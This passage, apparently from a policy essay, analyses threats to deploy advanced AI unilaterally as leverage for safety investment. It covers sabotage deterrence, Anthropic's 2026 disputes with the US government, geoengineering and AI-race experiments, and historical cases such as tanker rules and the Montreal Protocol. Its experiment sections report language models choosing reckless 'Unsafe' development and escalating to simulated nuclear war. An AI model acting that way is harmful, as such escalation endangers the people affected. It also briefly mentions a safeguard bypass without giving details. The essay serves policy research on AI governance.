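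Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of preventing attacks on an AI project. A state can protect the project, which lowers *q*; threaten to retaliate, which raises *k*; or reassure and reward potential attackers, which makes leaving the project alone more attractive. The threat of retaliation works best against an open strike. If a training run fails and nobody can prove why, the state doesn't know whom to punish, which keeps *k* low.

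Nuclear weapons make a strike on American or Chinese territory extremely risky. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to change this. A state could never be confident of destroying all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons, because it could not rehearse the attack and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. Even a much richer state with far better conventional forces could not safely invade. Fearon's argument also counts against Tan's assumption that the loser of the AI race could not retaliate.

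Most middle powers have no such weapons and would need a protector. A company relies on its government for defence against foreign attack, so the government's willingness to retaliate matters more than anything the company could build. The company can mostly just secure its computers and screen its staff, which makes covert sabotage harder but does little against a missile.

### Can the target see it coming and act in time?

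The threat of preventive sabotage is older than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international halt to advanced AI development, with the signatories willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Such plans assume that outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress and that stopping a project at that point will keep AI from surpassing people.

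AI Frontiers doubts that states could monitor each other closely enough. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and would not show up in satellite images. AI development may also be spread over many laboratories and sites. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, American intelligence could mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it needlessly. It could also miss a new design and discover the danger too late.

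Sudden jumps in progress would make the problem worse, because a developer might deploy a system, or lose control of it, before a rival understood what was happening. Each side would know this and might attack on weak evidence to avoid waiting too long. Each might also expect the other to think this way, and so try to strike first. Spying could bring the crisis closer, since an agent sent to monitor a project could also steal its secrets, and the project's owner could not tell which the agent had come to do.

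These objections apply less to a threat to deploy alone, because the threatener has to reveal its project. The target no longer needs to work out whether a system exists, though it still needs to find the system and decide whether there is time to stop it. The threatener would therefore be safest if it announced the threat only after it had finished training and hidden several copies of the weights, because destroying one data centre would then achieve little. But such a late announcement would leave the target little time for safety research, while an earlier one would also leave time for sabotage.

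Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff stable. Rivals should make clear in advance what they would do at each stage of a confrontation, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The model for that agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. States should also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help them distinguish a bid for dominance from a service for ordinary customers. A state that accepted these measures would give up much of its power to threaten deployment, because its project would be open to inspection and easy to disable.

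Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats part of a stable arrangement. That is plausible for China and the United States, but it doesn't address the worry about false alarms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, particularly if states cannot credibly promise restraint, but they still support a role for carefully designed deterrence alongside international cooperation.

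### Sanctions and lost supplies

Sanctions can defeat a threat without interfering with the AI system. In the two-move game, A gets 3 by deploying after a refusal and 2 by holding back. If the target can credibly promise sanctions that would lower A's payoff from deploying by more than 1, A will prefer to hold back, and the target can safely refuse to invest. The sanctions must depend on deployment, because they have no effect on A's choice if A expects to lose the same amount either way.

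Financial sanctions would cut a developer or a whole country off from banks and payment systems. Trade sanctions could stop deliveries of chips and raw materials, and cloud companies could refuse to serve a customer. The United States and its allies are best placed to use these measures because they control the dollar and much of the world's digital infrastructure. China could also impose some trade sanctions.

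A rich country can often survive trade restrictions for years by turning to its own suppliers and friendly neighbours, but a threat to deploy AI may also depend on speed. If a developer leads its rivals by six months, a chip shortage that delays it by a year removes its chance to deploy first. Restrictions on new chips do not affect those already installed, so a developer with a finished system and enough computers to run it could carry out its threat long before the shortage affected it.

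The chip supply is a weakness for both the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to AI chip production, so a conflict there could interrupt supplies to both. The United States is otherwise the country least exposed to outside pressure because of its currency and cloud companies. China is more vulnerable to sanctions, but its size and domestic developers would help it withstand them.

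A middle power could lose its chips, cloud services and models together. Even if the data centres are on its own soil, a foreign company may own them and depend on foreign suppliers for repairs and replacements. The country might get round this by stockpiling equipment before making the threat, but a large stockpile would be expensive and would attract attention.

### When a government disagrees with its own developer

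The hardest power for a company to resist may be its own country's government. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had two confrontations with the US government in 2026. In one it withheld something the government wanted, and in the other it tried to keep a product on the market.

The first began with a $200 million defence contract. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The defence department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to back down. Hegseth threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or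 to use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

The two penalties are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as too risky to use and the other treats it as too valuable to go without. The legal basis for compulsion was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that it depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side.

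Anthropic did not give way. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk. His department ordered its removal from defence systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work. The company sued over two designations. In August, a federal judge in California set one aside because the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

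On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a more broadly worded law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Training a model to refuse certain tasks was therefore enough to justify the designation. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now treat any contractor this way for enforcing restrictions the government disliked. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several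 similar rulings since 2018.

The punishment hurt Anthropic without crippling it. The company says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The ban that the appeals court upheld covers only defence work, so other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic. A rich developer with many other customers can apparently refuse its government a service and stay in business.

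At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for every customer the same day.

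Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the reasons for the directive. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method was narrow, had revealed only minor software flaws, and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other available models. Anthropic complied, although it thought the directive was a misunderstanding that should not have led to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

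The government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but a formal order took it off the market within hours.

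An American company that threatens to deploy against the US government's wishes is therefore in a weak position. A foreign government or rival company facing such a threat might do better to lobby American officials than to pay the developer. The threat might be stronger if the company were ready to publish the model's weights. The June order worked because Anthropic ran the models itself and could switch them off, which it could not have done with published copies. The US government could still punish the company after it published the weights, or stop it from publishing them if it learned of the plan.

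The February ultimatum also casts doubt on any promise to hold a system back. If a government can compel a developer to supply a model, the developer alone cannot guarantee that the model will stay unused. A foreign target would want the government's assurance as well as the company's.

A government making this threat needs its AI developers to cooperate. The US government has great power over American companies, but its dispute with Anthropic shows that they can refuse, go to court and sometimes win. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese companies must assist their government whenever it asks, so the Chinese government would probably find it easier to order a deployment or a delay. A middle power that only hosts an American company's data centre would have to persuade the company, and probably the US government too, before it could threaten to deploy the system inside.

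## How do people and AI models behave when such threats are tested?

Economists have tested parts of the theory by paying people to play simplified geoengineering games. Most of these studies examine *moral hazard*, the fear that people will do less to cut emissions once a technical fix is available. They compare groups that can deploy the fix with groups that can't, which also shows whether the prospect of someone deploying it alone makes the others contribute more.

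### Players who want different amounts of cooling

In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) assigned 120 students to new groups of three in each of 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 100 units of experimental money and chose how much to spend on protecting their group from a coming loss. Purely selfish players would spend nothing, but the group would do best if everyone spent everything. The players could not talk to each other.

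After five rounds, 57 of the students gained a second way to limit the loss. After seeing the group's contributions, each could choose a level of geoengineering at no cost, and the highest level anyone chose applied to all three players. Players preferred different levels, and too much or too little cost them money. The other 63 students continued without this option.

In the first five rounds, both sets of students contributed about 48 units each. Over the last ten, the average fell to 41 with the geoengineering option and 32.6 without it, so the option raised contributions by about a quarter. People usually give less as such games go on, and the option slowed that decline.

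Cherry and colleagues suggest that players contributed more in order to reduce the need for geoengineering and so protect themselves from whoever wanted the most of it. This resembles the anti-driver incentive in McEvoy's model, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even the players who wanted the most geoengineering contributed more. In the model, such a player, called the free driver, always contributes less. Despite the extra contributions, players still deployed about 25% more geoengineering than was best for the group.

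### A gamble that could ruin everyone

*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) describes an experiment in which deployment was a gamble. The 104 participants played in groups of four, and each group had 200 tokens in total. Each token contributed protected 1% of the tokens that the four players kept, so 100 contributed tokens protected everything. If a group contributed fewer than 100, any member could deploy a free technology that would either let everyone keep all their remaining tokens or fail and make everyone lose everything.

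The players knew the chance of success before they contributed. Fifty-six participants played twelve rounds without the technology, and 48 played twelve with it.

| Chance that deployment works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Players who deployed when their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment option | 78 | 8% | – |
| 90% | 65 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% | 15% |
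| 30% | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% | 7% |

Contributions rose by about a fifth when deployment was at least as likely to fail as to work. They fell when deployment would probably work, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors.

The theory does not predict this rise. A player who cares only about average earnings should deploy if the chance of success is greater than the share of tokens already protected. The indifference point was therefore 50 tokens with a 50% chance of success and 10 tokens with a 10% chance. Groups without the technology already contributed 78, so nobody should have wanted to deploy in those versions, and the option should have made no difference. With a 90% chance, the indifference point was 90 tokens, and groups could have prevented deployment by contributing more, but they had little reason to because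 deployment would probably save everyone.

Cherry and colleagues suspect that players feared a "rogue actor", and the last column of the table supports this. Only 15% of players deployed when the chance of success was 50%, but one deployer was enough. If the four members decided independently, nearly half of the groups that fell short would have included at least one deployer. At a 10% chance of success, about a quarter would have included one.

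So the option probably made players poorer, even though it made them contribute more. A group that contributed 78 tokens without the technology would keep 78% of the other 122, or about 95. A similar rough calculation gives about 86 tokens for groups with the technology, whether its chance of success was 50% or 10%, because so many of them would have lost everything to one member's gamble.

When players started with unequal numbers of tokens, the richer ones made most of the extra contributions. Those who started with 75 tokens gave six or seven more tokens when the chance of success was 50% or less, while those who started with 25 hardly changed what they gave. The richer players had more to lose, as a leading AI company would if a rival caused a catastrophe.

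### How much depends on harm, and on who can deploy

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One member of each group, called the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, which might not work but could do no harm. In *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering* (2022), Kline writes that the team found no evidence that the option reduced other efforts to prevent the disaster. Policymakers were nevertheless reluctant to use it, because they expected the others to contribute less if they did.

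A plausible reading of the three studies is that people contribute more when they fear deployment will hurt them, and otherwise contribute about the same as before. The 2023 experiment supports this most directly, because the same players faced different risks under otherwise identical rules. Their contributions rose sharply when the chance of ruin went from 10% to 50%, but barely changed between 50% and 90%. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) have since varied how effective the technology is and how certain its effects are, and again found that the option to deploy it generally increased cooperation.

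It is harder to tell whether the number of possible deployers matters. Andrews and colleagues studied a single decision-maker with a harmless technology, while the other two studies let anyone deploy something that could do damage. A threat from one AI developer would combine a single known deployer with serious harm. People might contribute less because they would have only one person's judgement to worry about, or more because they would know whom they had to satisfy.

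Neither harmful version quite matches Tuvalu's threat. In the 2023 game, a failed deployment ruined everyone, including the deployer, so nobody could gain at the others' expense. In the 2022 game, players could gain at others' expense, but they could choose any level of geoengineering, whereas Millard-Ball's argument depends on an all-or-nothing choice.

### Deployment without restraint, and with retaliation

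In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) studied deployment alone, without contributions. They ran six sessions, each with 24 students who made decisions in teams of two. Each team received 150 units per round. It paid 4 for every unit of geoengineering it produced and lost 10 for every unit the total was above or below the team's ideal. In the main version, six teams shared one climate. Two wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10.

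The six teams together would have earned the most if their geoengineering had totaled 6. The total averaged 9.8, almost exactly what the two most eager teams wanted, and the group earned 82% of the possible maximum, compared with 75% if there had been no geoengineering. But the teams that wanted the least geoengineering earned 70 each, when they would have earned 130 if nobody had deployed.

In half of the sessions, teams could also undo each other's geoengineering. The average total fell to 5.97, near the ideal, but the total varied widely from round to round. It was zero or less about 23% of the time and 15 or more about 16% of the time. Together the teams earned only 34% of the maximum, much less than they would have if the technology had not existed.

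| Total the team wanted | Average earnings, no countering | Average earnings, countering allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

Retaliation cost the free drivers the most, but it also halved the earnings of the teams they had harmed. Inequality rose further than the theory predicted. Teams lost 44% of the maximum by missing the best total and 22% by spending heavily to cancel each other out, which Abatayo and colleagues had expected to be the main loss. Many teams avoided extreme moves, perhaps to prevent escalation, and this made them harder for the others to predict. When only two teams shared a climate, they lost just 8% by missing the best total. A target that relies on retaliation therefore runs a greater risk of miscalculation when several parties can act at once.

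Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, 2024) repeated the test under several sets of rules. Deployment was too high under all of them, though slightly lower when players had unequal amounts of money and when the highest single choice, rather than the sum of all choices, set the level. On average, the free drivers deployed less than the theory predicted. Some people evidently hold back from imposing all they could on others, so the target of a threat might expect a little more restraint than the theory predicts.

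### A race with a prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a game with a prize for being first, which none of the games above offers. In it, 340 people recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player could choose Safe development and advance one step, or Unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

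The winner of the race could lose everything if they had chosen Unsafe in any round, but the loser faced no such risk. The winner's chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 90% maximum, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in five of nine rounds had a 50% chance of ending up with nothing.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted a difference between 60% and 90% but found none. A player's taste for gambling, which they measured separately, also made no clear difference to how often the player chose Unsafe.

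The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. Being behind was linked to more Unsafe choices after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

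Players in this game responded to recklessness with more recklessness, whereas the prospect of reckless deployment made people in the climate games contribute more. This is probably because caution was rewarded differently. Contributing in the climate games reduced the harm a player faced and could remove the need for deployment altogether. In the race, a careful player fell behind, and a disaster at the rival company would not have hurt it. The target of a threat to deploy AI would face both pressures, because it could be harmed by the threatener's disaster but could lose the prize by slowing down to prevent it.

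### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often the models and the human players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
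| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The human players varied much more than copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the humans, while almost all of the Claude games fell into two. The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move for humans and Claude Sonnet 5, the distance between the two companies for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

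A few words in the prompt could greatly change a model's behaviour. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead in races with three to five companies, it chose Unsafe in 6% of rounds if the prompt described a cautious executive and in 63% if it described a risk-taker. A developer that used such a model to negotiate could make it seem reckless with one sentence, so a target could infer little from the model's apparent boldness about whether the developer would really deploy.

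A model may also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out an expected payoff only 17% of the time. When they retold the same game as different stories, the model's share of Unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the table, and larger models may understand the game much better. Researchers should still test a model's comprehension before drawing conclusions about how it bargains.

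### Nuclear threats between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

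Threats seldom made the opponent back down. After a nuclear move, which could be anything from an alert to a strike, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. When the move involved actually using nuclear weapons, the rate was 18%. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did, even when losing.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win concessions with threats, but the games' rules probably contributed to it. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, and some scenarios told a leader that the opportunity might not come again, so conceding territory meant moving closer to defeat. But a company that agreed to spend more on safety might still win the race, particularly if the threatener slowed down in return.

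Payne also concludes that threats became more dangerous when both sides believed each other. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. But this conclusion rests on three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other's statements, made a nuclear move on the first turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

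An opponent's prediction of what a model would do seems to have mattered more than the opponent's confidence in that prediction. In games without a deadline, other models learned that GPT-5.2 reliably showed restraint, and they exploited this. A developer with the same reputation could easily convince a target that paying would keep the system unreleased, but would struggle to convince it that refusing would be dangerous.

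GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the change. If it did, a demand for safety investment could make a desperate target more aggressive, because such a demand needs a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Any threat that leaves something to chance carries this risk.

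### The missing experiment

No player in these experiments threatens to deploy an AI system unless another player invests in safety. Players in the climate games can deploy but can't make demands. The race game has no shared disaster or bargaining. Payne's models threaten each other over territory and survival.

A direct test could pair a threatener, A, with a target, B. B has 60 tokens and can buy up to ten units of safety for 3 tokens each. A sees how many units B has bought, then either deploys its system or holds it back. Holding back earns A 20 tokens plus 2 for each unit B bought, while deploying earns A 30 and costs B 30. A earns more by deploying if B buys fewer than five units and more by holding back if B buys more than five, so B can avoid losing 30 tokens by spending 18 on six units. If A couldn't deploy, B would do best to buy nothing.

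Researchers would randomly assign each pair to one of four conditions:

- A cannot deploy.
- A can deploy but cannot communicate with B.
- A can deploy, and can first tell B how many units it demands.
- A can also stake some tokens in advance, which it loses if B refuses and A then holds back.

The difference between the second and third conditions would show how much an explicit demand adds to the effect of the mere possibility of deployment. The researchers would need about 145 pairs in each condition to have a good chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, which is similar to the effect of raising the maximum risk above 10% in the race game.

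Two changes to the payoffs would test the harder parts of the theory. If deploying earned A only 15 tokens, A would prefer to hold even when B bought nothing, so B should ignore the demand unless A had staked more than 5 tokens. But players in the 2023 climate game feared deployments that made no financial sense, so many targets might give in to a bluff.

The other change would allow for the possibility that safety work makes an AI system easier to sell. Deploying could earn A 30 tokens plus 3 for each unit B had bought. Each unit would then increase A's gain from deploying, so B should buy nothing unless A could also commit to not deploying afterwards. If B bought units anyway, the experiment would show that a threat can lead to safety investment and still end in deployment.

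Later versions could add more targets, to test whether each target leaves the others to pay, or let B spend tokens on sabotage. Language models could also play, provided they first pass a comprehension test and make the same choices when the rules are reworded. Students playing for a few pounds may not behave like a government facing a catastrophe, so the researchers should also recruit officials and people who work at AI companies.

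## Have threats to act alone won protection for shared resources?

Outside the laboratory, governments have threatened to act alone over oil tankers, aircraft, a greenhouse gas and a rainforest. In some cases, a government with a large market said it would impose its own stricter rules. In others, officials warned of environmental damage unless somebody paid. The cases differ in what the government threatened to do, why others believed or doubted it, what power it had and what it won.

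### American rules for foreign tankers

Oil tankers used to wash out their cargo tanks with seawater, carry ballast water in some of them, and dump the oily mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that 400 tons of oil remained in an average tanker after one voyage. Tanks that hold only ballast water, called *segregated ballast*, prevent much of this pollution, but they added $5 million to the price of a ship and brought its owner no economic benefit.

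In 1972 the US Congress required the Coast Guard to submit its proposals for stricter tanker standards to an international conference. If other countries did not adopt the principles, the Coast Guard had to impose them alone by 1 January 1976, according to Maritime Reporter (1973). An automatic trigger like this can make a threat believable, but the Coast Guard's Admiral Bender openly wished to avoid "hasty or unilateral action" that could harm American commerce. The 1973 conference produced the MARPOL treaty, which required segregated ballast on new large tankers, but the US Senate had still not approved it four years later.

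A run of tanker accidents in and near American waters in the winter of 1976–77 led to a stronger threat. In his *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress* of 17 March 1977, President Carter announced rules for every tanker over 20,000 deadweight tons that called at an American port, whatever its flag. All of these tankers would need segregated ballast and better radar, steering and fire protection, and new ones would also need double bottoms. The rules would take full effect within five years. Carter also asked for an international conference and said the United States would accept alternatives that gave the same protection.

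The threat depended on access to American ports. In *Conference on Oil Tanker Transportation* (Vernberg, Altekruse and Butler, eds., 1979), the political scientist Mark Zacher attributes American influence largely to the many foreign ships that needed to serve the US market. Britain had led earlier efforts against oil pollution with much less success. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes the United States as having a far stronger preference for protection and far more power over others.

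There were still reasons to doubt the threat. The United States depended on imported oil, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Oil Spills* (1977) described it as uncertain whether the country would tighten its standards for tanker design and operation. But others besides Carter were pushing for the rules. The Coast Guard published draft regulations within 60 days. The Senate passed a bill that went further than Carter's proposals, and the House agreed to wait for the conference's outcome before acting. Environmental lawyers had also sued to make the Coast Guard adopt the original standards, and the court put the case on hold until the negotiations ended. If the talks had failed, a president who wanted to back down would have had to overcome all of them.

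Delegates from 62 countries met in London in February 1978. Sidney Wallace, a Coast Guard admiral who helped lead the American delegation, recalled in the proceedings that the talks nearly failed several times. After two weeks, the delegates produced two new treaties, including a protocol that strengthened MARPOL. The United States gave up its demand for double bottoms in return for segregated ballast tanks placed where they would shield the cargo. Owners of existing tankers could wash their tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, which was cheaper than fitting segregated ballast.

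Mitchell thinks that most shipping states opposed the new equipment rules and accepted them largely to avert the more expensive American proposal. This is the clearest success among the cases, though it is hard to say how large. Wallace cited an American analysis that the compromise would keep more oil out of the sea than the original proposals would have if every country had adopted them. Resources' *An Oil Spill and Its Aftermath* reports general agreement that the compromise was less effective than the original proposals against both accidents and routine discharges. Wallace had reason to favour the compromise because he had negotiated it, but its critics had no accurate estimate of the extra benefits of the original proposals either.

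A month after the conference, the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled 216,000 tons of crude oil. The tanker was only four years old and met every international safety requirement then in force.

### Passing the law first

The United States got its stronger standard after reversing the order. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, required tankers trading with the United States to have double hulls, which protect the sides as well as the bottom. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) explains that some older ships could continue for years. For example, single-hull tankers could unload at deepwater ports or into smaller vessels offshore until 2015.

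The United States proposed an international double-hull requirement in November 1990, after it had passed its own law. The National Academies trace the rule other countries later adopted to this proposal. By then it was clear that the United States would act alone. Tanker owners who wanted to serve the American market would eventually need double hulls anyway, so they had less reason to oppose the same requirement elsewhere.

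The better result in 1990 fits the theory that certainty makes a threat more effective, but doesn't prove it. A dozen years had passed, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill had given other governments their own reasons to want safer ships.

The United States also kept its own law after winning the international one. In 1992 its delegation supported the principles of the new rules but reserved its position because the technical details differed, according to MarineLink's *Double Hull Update*. It reserved its position again ten years later, when other countries amended the rules. It also declared that the 1990 act remained the standard for tankers entering American waters (MarineLink, 2002). In 1978, by contrast, Congress had passed a law close to the London compromise. A country that agrees to a common standard therefore can't be sure that the country threatening to act alone will give up its separate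 rules.

### Europe's charge on foreign airlines

The European Union tried something similar with aircraft emissions. From January 2012, its carbon market covered flights to and from European airports, including those of foreign airlines. An airline needed a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted over the whole journey, though it received most of them free. European governments had spent years waiting for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air travel, to act on emissions.

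The threat was credible. The law was already in force, and the EU's highest court had found it compatible with international law in December 2011, as Mondaq's *EU stops the clock on the ETS* explains. The EU also controlled access to a market that few large airlines could afford to leave. Sandbag's *Aviation and the EU ETS* (2013) found that some foreign carriers, including Korean Air and FedEx, complied with the full scheme.

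But other governments could retaliate against Europe. Officials from more than twenty countries met in Moscow in February 2012 to coordinate their response. *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists the measures they considered, including legal action, levies on European airlines and orders forbidding their own airlines to take part. Russia suggested it might stop European airlines flying over Siberia. China and India missed a deadline for supplying emissions data, and Chinese airlines froze Airbus orders worth about $14 billion, according to FlightGlobal.

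The frozen orders divided Europe, which had threatened to act alone. Airbus builds its planes in Britain, France, Germany and Spain, and representatives of all four governments met the company on 11 September. VoxEU's *Should EU suspend its airline emissions charge* reports that a British minister afterwards called the Chinese threat a "clear and present danger" to Airbus's order list. Europe would share the benefit of lower emissions with the rest of the world, but a few countries and one manufacturer would bear much of the cost of retaliation.

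On 9 November 2012, the ICAO Council set up a high-level group to work on a global scheme. Three days later, the EU's climate commissioner proposed to "stop the clock" on charges for flights into and out of Europe. Mondaq's *Aviation and the EU ETS* gives this sequence, which supports the EU's explanation that it wanted to give ICAO time. However, a committee was a small concession in return for suspending most of the charge. Transport & Environment's *Is China dictating Europe's climate policy?* cites a letter in which the head of Airbus told a Chinese official that the company had been influential in the decision. The campaign group concluded that European governments had given China a veto over their policy. The letter is good evidence that Airbus lobbied for the suspension, but Airbus had an obvious reason to exaggerate its influence to a customer.

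The EU said it would bring the charge back if ICAO made no progress by the following autumn. In October 2013, ICAO's members agreed only to develop a scheme for approval in 2016. The EU did not restore the charge on long-haul flights and has since extended the exemption several times.

ICAO adopted its scheme, CORSIA, in 2016. Airlines must buy *offsets*, credits for emission cuts made elsewhere, but only for growth in the industry's international emissions above a baseline. Countries could choose whether to join the early phases. The European threat probably hastened this agreement, since governments had discussed aviation emissions for many years with little result. But the EU had wanted airlines to hold permits for all their emissions on European routes, so the agreement was much weaker than its own law.

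The charge survived within Europe. Sandbag counted 1,043 operators that complied in 2012, and they produced more than 98% of the emissions from flights inside the EU. The cost was small. Ryanair paid about €0.13 per passenger and charged its customers €0.25, making a windfall of €8 million. Foreign governments therefore can't have resisted only because of the immediate expense. They also objected to Europe's claim to regulate emissions outside its own airspace.

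The EU had used a trade threat successfully nine years earlier. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida oranges, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The World Trade Organization, which both sides recognised, had approved the EU's retaliation in advance, and it would have affected only the United States. The aviation charge had the approval of Europe's own court and applied to everybody, which made it easy for the targets to unite.

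### The trade ban nobody had to enforce

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have kept making the chemicals and sold them to everyone else. To prevent this, the treaty bans trade between members and non-members in these chemicals and in products containing them. The threat came from a group rather than one country, but there was the same doubt about whether anyone would carry it out.

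Barrett argues that the ban was credible because it would have helped the members that imposed it. When some countries cut production, factories elsewhere can expand to make up the difference, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose the members cut their use of a chemical by 100 tonnes, but outsiders make 40 extra tonnes and sell the members products containing it. By refusing those imports, the members protect both the ozone layer and their own manufacturers. They would want to do that even if it persuaded nobody to join, so in Schelling's terms the ban was a warning. According to Barrett, the members never had to impose it.

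The treaty also rewarded countries for joining. Poorer members had more time to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by rich countries covered their costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Rabe (2026) adds that some large American chemical companies were already patenting substitutes, so they wanted other countries to stop using the old products. The trade ban could not have worked as well if the substitutes had been expensive or if the richest producers had fought it.

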